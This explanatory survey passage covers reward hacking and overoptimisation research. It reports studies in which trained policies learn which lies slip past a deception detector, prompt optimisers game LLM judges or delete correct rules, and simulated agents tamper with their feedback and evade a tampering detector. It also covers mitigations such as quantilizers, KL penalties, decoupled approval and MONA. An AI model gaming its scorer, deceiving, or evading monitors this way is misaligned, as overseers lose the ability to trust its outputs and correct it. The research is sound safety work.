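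The team selected or reweighted replies from a fixed model rather than training any policies. This approximates the ideal result of KL-penalised training but leaves out what happens during training. The theory also predicts a plateau where Gao and colleagues saw a fall, because it assumes a scorer that uses its data perfectly. Such a scorer would rate an unfamiliar reply as average, whereas a real one may rate it as superb.

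### Search by a robot planner

A scorer can come under optimisation pressure even when nobody trains a policy on it. Many robots plan by simulating candidate sequences of actions, scoring them and acting on the best. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) studied this kind of planning with a scorer learned from human preferences. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.) At each step, their planner took a plan from a policy trained by imitation, made 256 noisy variations of it, averaged them with weights based on their scores, and carried out the first action of the average. A gentle search weighted the variations almost equally, while a hard search gave almost all the weight to the top-scoring one.

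They prove a simple bound on how misleading the score can be:

|true gain − gain in score| ≤ error spread × distance moved.

The error spread is the standard deviation of the scorer's error across the candidate plans, so an error common to all the plans doesn't change it. The distance moved is the standard deviation of the weights, scaled to average one. Choosing at random among the best k of N plans gives a distance of √(N/k − 1). The bound follows because the difference between the two gains is the covariance of the weights with the errors, and a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations.

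Searching harder raises the score more, but the scorer must be much more accurate for the bound to guarantee a true gain. Suppose the scores of 256 plans are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Taking the best plan raises the score by about 2.8 but moves a distance of 16, so the bound guarantees a true gain only if the error spread is below about 0.18. Choosing at random from the best half raises the score by only 0.8 but moves a distance of 1, so the error spread can be as high as 0.8.

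The table gives the average true return on four simulated tasks. In the "perfect scorer" case, the planner uses the true reward, so comparing the other results with this case separates the scorer's errors from the planner's.

| Task and labels | Imitation policy alone | Perfect scorer, hard search | Learned scorer, gentle search | Learned scorer, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running (HalfCheetah), crowd labels | 412 | 980 | 480 | 262 |
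| Hopping (Hopper), crowd labels | 502 | 396 | 468 | 356 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 1,090 | 707 | 504 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 1,090 | 851 | 216 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 1,139 | 950 | 436 |

In every row, hard search with the learned scorer did worse than gentle search with it, and worse than the imitation policy alone. The human labels led to the largest drop. Under hard search, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, although the imitation policy opened it every time.

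The hopper is a partial exception, because hard search also hurt performance there with the perfect scorer. The planner looked only 20 steps ahead, so it could choose a plan that looked good over those steps but led to a fall later. Opening a window was a clearer exception. Hard search with a learned scorer raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392, whatever the number of labels. Perturbing the imitation policy's plan did little harm on that task, and the scorer was good enough to make up for it.

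The usual check, which measures how often a scorer agrees with preference labels held back from training, did not reveal the problem. Agreement ranged from 75 to 97 per cent, and the highest figure belonged to the human-label drawer scorer that failed completely. The person who labelled the 300 pairs of drawer clips couldn't tell 55 of the pairs apart, and training treated the two clips in each of those as equally good. Those close pairs mattered because a planner has to choose among many similar plans. When Bakshi and Bose used true return to decide which clip was better in all 300 pairs, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It never opened the drawer when they labelled the pairs the same way but kept only those the person had been able to decide.

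Bakshi and Bose therefore test the scorer on the planner's own proposals. The drawer scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels had a held-out accuracy of 0.88, but on those proposals its correlation with true return was only 0.07. Their stopping rule works as follows:

1. Someone ranks 100 pairs of the planner's proposals by quality.
2. The share that the scorer orders the same way gives an estimate of its error spread.
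3. At each step, the planner searches harder until moving further would add less to the score than the estimated error could take away.
4. If the scorer's rankings are no better than chance, the planner doesn't search at all.

When pairs were ranked by true return, the rule kept 86 to 94 per cent of the imitation policy's return on the drawer and plate tasks, and every run succeeded. Hard search on the same scorers succeeded in 8 of 10 runs on the drawer and 6 of 10 on the plate. But the imitation policy did better on its own, so the rule mostly limited the damage from a poor scorer. The rule also lost some of the benefit on the window task. When the 100 comparisons came from the person whose labels had trained the scorer, the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs, because the check had the same mistakes as the scorer.

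Taking half of the 500 drawer labels from the planner's own trajectories helped more, raising hard search's return from 504 to 834. This supports Ryan's view that labels are most useful where the policy is currently going. These are small simulated tasks, most with 10 runs per setting, so the numbers themselves shouldn't be carried over to language models.

### Choosing at random from the top

Choosing at random among the best few options is an older idea. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk. Her *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q.

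Sampling from the top fraction q of a base distribution, as ranked by the scorer, limits expected harm even if the scorer is wrong. Each action in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before and every other action becomes impossible, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, whichever actions turn out to be harmful. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the limit as 10 times the base distribution's expected harm for the top 10 per cent, and 100 times for the top 1 per cent. No other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

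Best-of-n has a similar limit, because it can make a reply at most n times as likely as it is under the policy being sampled. The three-answer model shows how the methods compare.

| Method | Share of exploits | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.1% | 1.10 |
| KL penalty at its best setting (h = 1.5) | 6.3% | 1.25 |
| Random choice from the top 10% | 1% | 1.98 |
| Random choice from the top 1% | 10% | 1.80 |
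| Random choice from the top 0.1% | 100% | 0 |
| Best of 10 | 1.0% | 1.63 |
| Best of 100 | 9.5% | 1.81 |
| Best of 1,000 | 63% | 0.74 |

The quantilizer does far better than the KL penalty here because it treats scores of 2 and 4 the same. Both are in the top 10 per cent, so both become 10 times as likely. The KL penalty gives more weight to the higher score, so it favours the exploit more as h grows. A quantilizer at 10 per cent has moved 2.3 nats from the starting model, and a KL-penalised policy that moved equally far would produce 37 per cent exploits and have a true value of about 0.96.

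The example makes the method look better than it is, because good answers and exploits together make up exactly 10 per cent of the starting model's answers. Choosing from the top 20 per cent would include ordinary answers and give a true value of 1.49. Developers would have to choose q without knowing where the good answers end, and a small q requires many samples.

How much optimisation a scorer can bear also depends heavily on the base distribution. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* argues that people may forget to penalise some failures, but are unlikely to forget the mistakes they often make themselves. If so, the failures missing from the score should be rare in a distribution based on human behaviour. *Countdown-Code* shows how this can go wrong, since its demonstrations already contained cheats that had passed the visible test.

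MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent picks from the top 10 per cent at each of two steps, some pairs of actions become 100 times as likely, and after six steps the factor is a million. Developers can avoid this for a chat model that writes a single reply by ranking whole replies. An agent that takes thousands of actions would have to rank entire plans, and sampling enough of those is much harder. Taylor found another problem when ordinary actions already tend to have very good or very bad results. The harms and benefits may balance in the base distribution, but a quantilizer can multiply the harm without increasing the benefit as much.

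### When a KL penalty fails

Most developers who limit optimisation use a KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early, because with or without it, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely if the scorer's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger. A policy can then get an enormous average score while staying almost identical to the starting model.

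In the proof, the policy produces errors larger than some threshold t with probability c/t, which adds at least about c to the mean score. Suppose the starting model produces errors above t with probability 1/t², a heavy tail, and let c = 10. The change then requires a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats when t = 1,000, and only about 0.00015 when t = 1,000,000. A policy can therefore add 10 points to its mean score with as little KL divergence as one likes. It still behaves normally almost all the time, so its true value hardly differs from that of the starting model. If the starting model instead produced errors above t with probability e^(−t), the same change would require about 10 nats however large t was.

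Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises true value without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value itself is light-tailed with no upper limit. But independence is a strong assumption, and they say it seems not to hold in practice. It fails for the three-answer scorer, which overrates the worthless answers. Hard optimisation therefore ruins the policy, even though the scorer's errors are bounded and so have no heavy tail.

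When Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, scored very highly. The best sequence was so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would have used 13.35 nats and raised the mean score by less than 0.03. A heavy tail therefore seems unlikely to explain ordinary reward hacking with scorers like these. Later scorers may have heavier tails, though Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded score would rule out this failure. Even with a heavy tail, training may never find a policy that exploits it.

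A more common danger is an exploit that the starting model already produces often. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model as a prior belief about which replies are good and the score as evidence that updates it. An exploit that is already likely under the prior needs little evidence. Raising an exploit to half of all replies takes 6.2 nats of KL divergence if it began at one in a million, 2.8 if it began at one in a thousand, and only 0.5 if it began at one in ten. The penalty measures only how far the policy has moved from the starting model, so it protects that model's bad habits as well as its good ones.

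*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a related problem for more advanced agents. A language model's starting point is usually a prediction of what people would write. A predictor that is unsure what a trusted person would do may give some probability to things that person would never do, and a KL penalty allows the policy to do them. Using algorithmic information theory, the paper shows that the penalty stops being a reliable control on an advanced agent if the agent starts from a Bayesian prediction of a trusted policy. Current systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, but experiments training a language model with reinforcement learning found evidence that the result may matter in practice. As a theoretical alternative, the paper suggests replacing the rule in its title with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

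## Whether it matters that the policy learns from its own scored attempts

A KL penalty limits how far a policy moves, whatever it moves towards. Developers can also have the policy learn about the scorer from a fixed set of comparisons, as in DPO, instead of from its own scored replies, as in GRPO. If trial and error is what turns scoring errors into exploits, developers could keep a flawed scorer and change only the training method.

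In theory, DPO and reinforcement learning on the score have the same incentive. DPO is derived from the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem, so with unlimited comparisons and the same β it would end at the same policy, including the same exploits.

In practice the two methods learn from different answers. Suppose developers draw 10,000 pairs of answers from the starting model in the three-answer example and label them with the flawed scorer. If 0.1 per cent of the model's answers are exploits, about 20 of these 20,000 will be, and the labels will favour nearly all of them. If exploits made up one answer in a million, there would be a 98 per cent chance that the pairs contained none, in which case the labels could not train the policy to prefer them. An on-policy run keeps drawing new answers, and once it draws an exploit, the next update makes that exploit more common.

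### A lie detector among the labellers

Cundy and Gleave compared the two methods on a scorer with a known weakness. They assume that a developer has cheap labellers, who miss lies and tend to prefer them, and expensive labellers, who recognise lies and reject them. A lie detector can reduce the cost by picking out the replies that the expensive labellers should check. Training then works as follows:

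1. The expensive labellers mark replies as true or false in 5 per cent of the dataset, and the developer trains a detector on the results.
2. The detector screens the replies in the rest of the data. Expensive labellers review whatever it flags, and cheap labellers judge everything else.
3. The developer trains the policy on the resulting preferences, using either DPO or GRPO.

The dataset, DolusChat, has 65,000 examples written by commercial language models. Each contains background facts given to an assistant, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer that contradicts the facts. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies it and says usage is up 12 per cent.

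A fixed rule stood in for both kinds of labeller. It gave a lie that escaped the detector a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1, and a lie that the detector caught −1. The Bradley-Terry formula turned these rewards into choices, so an uncaught lie beat the truth 73 per cent of the time and a caught lie beat it about 12 per cent of the time. (The paper puts the second figure at 5 per cent, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

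Both methods started from the same model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on the preferred answers, and used the same labels. DPO trained on the comparisons directly. For GRPO, the team first trained a reward model on the comparisons, then had the policy write eight answers to each prompt and reinforced those the reward model scored highest.

The detector wasn't used after the labelling, so it never checked the GRPO policy's answers during training. The policy could learn about the detector's weaknesses only through a reward model trained on the labels. The detector also reads the hidden states of the original Llama model, so a policy can get past it only by changing what it writes, not by changing its own internal workings.

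### Which lies pass

When the detector caught fewer than about 75 per cent of lies, policies trained with GRPO lied in more than 85 per cent of their answers. The paper gives this threshold as 60, 70 or 75 per cent in different passages. Policies trained with DPO lied in fewer than 25 per cent of answers at realistic detection rates, and their lying rose gradually as the detector got worse.

Some arithmetic helps to show what GRPO had learned. Suppose a policy lies without regard to the detector, which catches each lie with probability t. The average reward for a lie is then

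t × (−1) + (1 − t) × 2 = 2 − 3t.

Telling the truth earns 1, so indiscriminate lying earns more only if t is below one third. The table applies this formula to three policies that Cundy and Gleave examined closely, using 100 prompts for each.

| Method | Lies caught during labelling | Average reward for an indiscriminate lie | Lies among the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |
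| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |

The GRPO policy in the second row lied almost all the time, although lying indiscriminately would have earned it much less than honesty. It had probably learned which lies pass, since a lie that always passes earns 2.

This calculation is approximate because the policy was trained on a learned reward model, not directly on these rewards. Calculating from the labels gives a similar threshold. A reward model that couldn't distinguish caught lies from uncaught ones would rate lies above the truth only if the labels favoured lies in more than half of pairs, which requires t to be below about 0.38. At a detection rate of 57 per cent, the labels favoured the truth in about 62 per cent of pairs, but GRPO still produced a policy that lied in 93 per cent of its answers.

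The detector's scores support this. Nearly all of that policy's answers fell below the threshold used in labelling, but many still scored much higher than truthful answers. Training seems to have pushed the lies below the threshold without making them look honest to the detector.

DPO policies lied at a rate much closer to the rate at which the labels favoured lies. With a detector that caught 82 per cent of lies, the labels favoured the lie in about 23 per cent of pairs, and the DPO policy lied in 15 per cent of its answers. Cundy and Gleave suggest that DPO learned roughly how often the labels favoured lies but not which features let a lie get past the detector. DPO had only one pair of answers per prompt to learn from, whereas GRPO could compare eight of the policy's own attempts and reinforce whichever worked.

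The same formula shows why a developer might be tempted to use a detector. In one of Cundy and Gleave's examples, a tenth of 120,000 replies are lies, and the developer can afford 18,000 expensive checks. Random checks would catch 15 per cent of the lies, so lying would still be rewarded on average. If the developer used a cheap detector trained on only 300 lies to choose which replies to check, the same number of checks could catch 80 per cent, and the average reward for indiscriminate lying would fall to −0.4. But this advantage disappears if the policy learns to evade the detector.

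### What kept GRPO honest

Even when the detector catches 95 per cent of lies, the other 5 per cent earn the highest reward, so the policy still has an incentive to find them. GRPO nevertheless produced a mostly honest policy at that detection rate. The reward model may have been trained on too few uncaught lies to learn what they had in common. The preference data contained 58,500 pairs, which would include about 2,900 uncaught lies at a detection rate of 95 per cent and about 25,000 at 57 per cent.

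A more accurate reward model made the problem worse. Cundy and Gleave trained a second reward model directly on the rewards, which showed whether each lie had been caught. The detector then had to catch about 75 per cent of lies, up from about 60 per cent, for a policy trained with GRPO to stay honest. The second model predicted the labels better, and the labels rewarded uncaught lies. Improving a reward model's fit to flawed labels can therefore make an exploit easier to learn.

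Small differences in what the reward model had learned accompanied large differences in the policy's behaviour. When the detection rate fell from 88 to 70 per cent, the share of uncaught lies that the second reward model recognised rose from about 35 to 55 per cent, while the policy's rate of lying rose from about 25 to 90 per cent. Cundy and Gleave doubt that better recognition alone explains the increase in lying. Repeated reinforcement might account for the rest, because a policy needs only one style of lie that reliably scores well.

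A stronger KL penalty also helped. With a detector that caught about 68 per cent of lies, policies trained with a penalty weight (β) below 0.05 gave undetected lies in about 90 per cent of their answers. Lying fell towards zero as β rose. Answers also became more uniform as β fell, and at one very low setting they all followed the same template. The penalty worked here because the starting model rarely lied. When the detector caught about 91 per cent of lies, β made much less difference.

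The stronger detector was the weaker one with a lower threshold, so it raised more false alarms, flagging 1 per cent of truthful answers instead of 0.1 per cent. In the main experiment, a false alarm only wasted an expensive check, since the labeller would see that the answer was true.

In a preliminary variant, Cundy and Gleave avoided about 48,600 expensive checks by assuming that every response the detector flagged was a lie. The results were similar at detection rates between 50 and 90 per cent, but lying seemed to increase again above that. They suspect that the truthful answers wrongly marked as lies taught the reward model what triggers the detector. The evidence is weak because the increase depends heavily on a single policy.

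### What the comparison leaves open

The experiment gives good evidence that the choice of training method matters, but fresh outputs may not explain the whole difference. GRPO also used a separate reward model and ran for a different amount of training, while DPO had an added term that directly encourages the policy to imitate the preferred answers. The experiment also didn't control for how far each policy moved from its starting point. A cleaner test would run GRPO's update on stored answers, or run DPO on fresh ones, and keep everything else the same.

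At a detection rate of about 90 per cent, DPO policies lied in fewer than 10 per cent of their answers even when β was extremely low. This makes it less likely that DPO merely applied the same pressure as GRPO more weakly. But GRPO was also fairly insensitive to β at that detection rate, so a sweep of β with a weaker detector would be more informative.

All the results come from one dataset, simulated labellers and models with at most 8 billion parameters. The detector was tested on the same kind of conversations it was trained on, which probably overstates how well it would work on others. The policies also began as chat models that their developer had already trained to be honest. The original Llama model lied in 22 per cent of its answers, often because the background facts said somebody had compromised the assistant and was forcing it to lie. A model that was more deceptive at the start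 might remain so under DPO.

It's also unclear whether larger models would make the policy more or less honest. The detector became slightly more accurate as the model it read grew from 1 to 70 billion parameters, which should favour honesty. But larger reward models would probably need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses. The trained policies, at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, showed no clear trend with size.

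### Overoptimisation without fresh outputs

DPO did well in this experiment, but it can still overoptimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, to train models to summarise Reddit posts. All three methods learn directly from a fixed file of comparisons. The researchers tried seven values of β on models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with ones written by people.

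As the policy moved further from its starting point, its win rate rose and then fell. Policies with a weak constraint often did best after a quarter of a pass through the data and got worse with further training. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described these curves well, though a simple quadratic in the same distance did about as well. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between preferred and rejected replies instead of pushing them further and further apart.

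Since nobody scored the policy's own outputs, trial and error can't explain the decline. Rafailov and colleagues trace it to the small number of replies in the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, A, B and C, and the starting model gives A and B equal probability. The data compare A with B twice, and each is preferred once. DPO's training loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, so it is the same for a policy that gives each of them 50 per cent as for one that gives each 1 per cent and C the other 98. The data contain no information about C, which could be excellent or nonsense.

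The team saw this in a toy problem with a single comparison between two sequences of actions. DPO, IPO and SLiC all made the sequences in the data less likely and moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside it.

Learning from fresh outputs would help with this kind of failure. In reinforcement learning, a policy that drifted towards C would start producing it, and the scorer could give it a low score. The KL penalty would also increase. DPO gets no such feedback, so it can drift without being corrected, but it also isn't steered towards outputs that fool the scorer.

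DPO can still learn mistakes in the labels. Labellers often prefer longer answers, and earlier work had found that DPO keeps making answers longer after the extra length has stopped improving them. Rafailov and colleagues found that the smallest model relied on length much more than the larger ones did. Overoptimisation continued when they corrected for length, which suggests that the policies were also exploiting other features.

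The two experiments are reasonably consistent. A common bias, such as a preference for length, appears in so many comparisons that a policy can learn it without trial and error. An exploit that depends on careful wording is much harder to learn from a fixed dataset, and trial and error made a large difference for this kind of exploit in Cundy and Gleave's results.

### Self-revision against a judge

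Trial and error can happen without changing the model's weights. A model can revise an answer after reading a judge's comments, and an automated system can rewrite a model's instructions until the model's score improves. In both cases the score affects what the system produces next.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied revision using 23 personal essays written for college applications. One copy of a model, the judge, scored each essay against a rubric and suggested improvements. Another copy, the author, rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times. The team hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to grade the essays with the same rubric. Three people graded each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay.

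With GPT-3.5 as both writer and judge, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which levelled off and then dropped in the last round. People and the judge agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving. Human scores for depth of ideas, detail and style stopped rising after one revision or later fell. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller and the human scores were still rising towards the end.

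The gap was clear when the author and judge copies saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger when both saw three than when both saw one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that shared context leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way, so the author makes changes that the judge wrongly rewards.

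However, when they gave the same essays to a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that hadn't seen the conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the essays alone don't explain the inflated scores. The original judge may have given higher scores because it had seen the earlier drafts, or because the conversation showed that the author had followed its advice. The scoring error still grows as the loop runs, but it's weaker evidence that the author learned to write text that exploits the judge.

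### Prompts tuned to a judge

Prompt tuning provides clearer examples of exploits in the text. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an engineer's several months of running systems, mostly for contract review, in which one language model rewrites another's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. One judge checked whether the system's explanation for flagging a clause matched a human reviewer's. The optimising model exploited the judge's preference for certain terms by instructing the system to begin every explanation with a set passage full of them. The pass rate rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system became no more precise at finding faults in contracts.

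In another case, the optimiser was supposed to improve the instructions for a judge of software quality, but it replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced text that the evaluation program couldn't read, and the program filled in a 3 out of 5 for every missing score. Because 3 was close to the average reference score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken prompt. The mistake was in the program around the judge, which nobody had thought of as part of the scorer.

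Wrong labels also caused lasting damage. A fault in the software that imported human feedback had marked some bad contract clauses as acceptable, so when the system correctly flagged missing tax clauses, the judge scored this as a mistake and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

Wahi's paper shows that such failures can happen when every model's weights stay fixed. It can't show how often they happen, because it is a field report with test suites of 9 to 100 cases and pass rates from single runs. A changed prompt affects every later answer, whereas a bad revision in a conversation may affect only one.

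### Whether weight updates make it worse

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compares reinforcement learning with methods that don't change the model's weights. The researchers built 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 were based on real regulations with later amendments removed. The other 40 contained loopholes that they had planted, some in realistic settings and some in invented worlds. A 30-billion-parameter model wrote plans, and another model simulated the outcomes and scored them. The researchers measured how many of the known loopholes each method found with the same number of attempts.

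| Method | Real regulations | Planted, realistic | Planted, invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large batch of samples | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Evolutionary prompt search | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |

In the repeated methods, including reinforcement learning, new rules closed loopholes as the model found them. Reinforcement learning did best on the real regulations, where several loopholes could interact and the search had to continue after earlier ones were closed, but it did not lead on either planted set. Liu and colleagues conclude that weight updates help the search reach new loopholes. However, drawing many plans from the unchanged model found over half of them. Updating the weights therefore seems to extend the search in some settings, though the original model could already find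 much of what the updated one does.

This may also explain why a KL penalty hardly reduced the discovery of loopholes in the three rule systems where the team tested it. The penalty kept the policy close to a model that already wrote plans with loopholes, whereas the model in Cundy and Gleave's work rarely lied to begin with.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a small numerical example of why no method is always safest. The example has five possible outputs, and the starting model's average true value is 0.31. When the scorer overrates two rare, poor outputs, choosing the highest-scoring of very many samples lowers the average true value to 0.10. A restricted form of adjustment, standing in for prompt tuning, can't concentrate entirely on the worst output and ends at 0.60. When the scorer instead overrates the most common output, which is worthless, the same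 restricted adjustment ends at 0.04. As with a KL penalty, restricting how a method can change the model does little against an exploit that the model already produces often.

### The price of learning off-policy

Training without trial and error usually sacrifices some performance, according to the comparisons that Cundy and Gleave cite. Their own experiment can't measure this loss because DolusChat labels answers only as truthful or deceptive, not by how useful they are. The experiment therefore couldn't have detected whether a more honest DPO policy was also less helpful.

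Off-policy training saves computation. On two H100 GPUs, a full DPO experiment took about 6 hours and a GRPO experiment about 16, including the time to train the detector and the starting model.

One possible compromise is to refresh the preference data with the policy's latest replies, as in Tülu 3. Each refresh lets training correct the kinds of replies the policy has drifted towards since the last one. It also adds a round of trial and error, because a new reply that exploits the scorer can win its comparison and make that exploit more common in the next batch.

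## Whether a policy can be kept from profiting by influencing its scorer

A policy can't change the labels in a fixed file of comparisons, but if it learns from ratings of its fresh outputs, it may be able to influence those ratings. Training will then reinforce whatever influence raises its score. Developers can keep a test file out of an agent's reach, but not a person it talks to every day. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant trained on its user's satisfaction, which might learn to shift the user's preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

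Researchers at DeepMind proposed two methods that keep the training loop but change which ratings can reinforce which actions. Decoupled approval prevents an action from being reinforced by a rating that the action itself may have corrupted. MONA stops a high score from reinforcing the earlier steps that made that score easy to get.

### Taking one action and rating another

Both methods rely on *approval*, an overseer's rating of how good an action is, given its long-term consequences. An ordinary reward covers only what has just happened, so the algorithm has to add up later rewards to evaluate an action. With approval, the overseer has already considered the later consequences, so the policy can learn to take the most approved action at each step. This is called *myopic optimisation*.

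Approval doesn't prevent tampering by itself. Suppose an agent can press a button that adds ten points to the next rating. If the next rating is for pressing the button, the press earns ten points it doesn't deserve. Developers could have the overseer rate every action before the policy takes it, but the policy would then have to wait for a person at each step. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait:

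1. The policy observes the current situation.
2. It draws one action to take and, independently, one action to be rated, using the same probabilities for both.
3. It takes the first action, which may interfere with the rating process.
4. The overseer rates the second action, and the policy receives that rating with any corruption included.
5. The update uses the rating to adjust the probability of the second action only.

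An example in the paper has two actions. Call them "work", which has a true approval of 1, and "press", which has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating comes next. If the policy chooses each half the time, it receives these ratings:

| Action taken | Rating when "work" is rated | Rating when "press" is rated |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Press | 11 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

Without decoupling, the policy is always rated on the action it took, so work scores 1 and press scores 10. When the rated action is drawn independently of the action taken, work leads by one point, its true advantage. The bonus is still given, but to both actions equally often.

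The general proof is short. Let δ(k) be the true approval of the rated action k, let c be the amount that tampering adds, and let g(k) be the gradient of the log-probability of k. The average update is

average of [(δ(k) + c) × g(k)] = average of [δ(k) × g(k)] + (average of c) × (average of g(k)).

The last term is a product of two averages because c depends on the action taken, which the policy drew independently of k. The average of g(k) over the policy's own draws is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. The last term is therefore zero, and the average update is the same as it would be with honest ratings, whether or not the overseer recognises the tampering.

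The cancellation holds only on average, and single updates can be very noisy. Suppose the policy in the example has one parameter, the log-odds of pressing. The average push on it is −0.25 per step, with a standard deviation of about 3.7, so it takes about 220 steps for the standard error of the average to fall to 0.25. Subtracting the mean rating as a baseline reduces the number of steps to about 100.

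The two draws must also stay unrelated over the whole of training. Uesato and colleagues built a second version on Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action's value. When the estimates favour pressing, the policy both presses more often and has pressing rated more often. Pressing is therefore rated more often when ratings are inflated, even though the draws are independent at each step. The team corrected for this by giving more weight to ratings of rarely drawn actions. In the two-action example, the estimates favoured work more than 80 per cent of the time in 98 of 100 runs with the correction, 15 of 100 without it, and none of 100 without decoupling.

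The idea is older than decoupled approval. Paul Christiano's *approval-directed agents*, first described in 2014, learn from an overseer's opinion of a possible action in the current situation, whether or not they take it. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracles* (2017) are question-answering systems that never train on feedback about an answer their human supervisor has seen, so they gain nothing by giving answers that influence the reader. Decoupled approval adds a specific rule for choosing the rated action and a proof of what that rule achieves.

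### Apples and movable blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a 3D simulation where an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple, worth 10, is behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should gather the small ones first. The agent receives feedback through two blocks in the simulation, which it can push or throw. The distance between the blocks encodes the feedback value. The team counted an episode as tampering if the encoded value ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

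| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval without decoupling | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval rows are for the policy-gradient version. The agent with secure rewards gained nothing from moving the blocks, so it presumably disturbed them by accident. Decoupled approval reduced tampering to the same level.

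Most of the reduction in tampering came from replacing rewards with myopically optimised approval. Even without decoupling, the approval agent didn't go looking for the blocks, because a later high rating couldn't reinforce the walk towards them. It did tamper when it came across them on its way to the apples, and decoupling removed most of this tampering.

In a second task, approval agents trained by policy gradients tampered in 1 per cent of episodes with or without decoupling. Those trained by Q-learning tampered in 1 per cent without it and 3 per cent with it. The overseer in this task had learned to penalise tampering, while the one in the apple task ignored it. Decoupling therefore seems to matter most when the agent comes across chances to tamper during its normal work and the overseer doesn't notice the tampering. The team also randomly generated 1,000 small environments in which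 tampering could outweigh the real rewards. The agent earned more than 80 per cent of its overseer's return in all of them with decoupling, but in only 35 per cent of them without it.

The results might be worse with human overseers. The simulated overseer was a neural network that the team had trained on the true rewards, and it could accurately rate any action at any moment. The approval agents therefore had better information than the standard agent, which may explain part of the large gap in return.

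The detector's failure is informative because it had looked reliable. Uesato and colleagues trained it on labelled examples of tampering and honest behaviour. When they tested it on a standard agent that wasn't in its training data, it caught every episode with tampering. They then trained a new agent with the detector's estimated probability of tampering as a penalty, and ended the episode whenever that estimate passed 50 per cent. The agent eventually learned to move the blocks in ways the detector didn't recognise. It tampered in 84 per cent of episodes, and in 46 per cent of all episodes it did so without setting off the detector.

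When the team gave the same penalty to the agent with secure rewards, tampering fell from 6 to 2 per cent. That agent gained nothing by evading the detector, so the penalty only discouraged accidental tampering. By contrast, the policies in Cundy and Gleave's work that learned which lies a detector misses had been rewarded for undetected lies. Using a detector as a penalty seems much safer once developers have removed the reward for evading it.

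### Removing the reward for preparation

In the apple task, myopic training kept the agent from walking over to the blocks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) built a method around this effect, called *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). It targets *multi-step* exploits, which need at least two steps, such as weakening a test and then passing it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with its own reward and every reward that follows, while MONA replaces the later rewards with the overseer's approval:

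ordinary credit for step i = reward at i + reward at i+1 + … + final reward

MONA credit for step i = reward at i + approval at i

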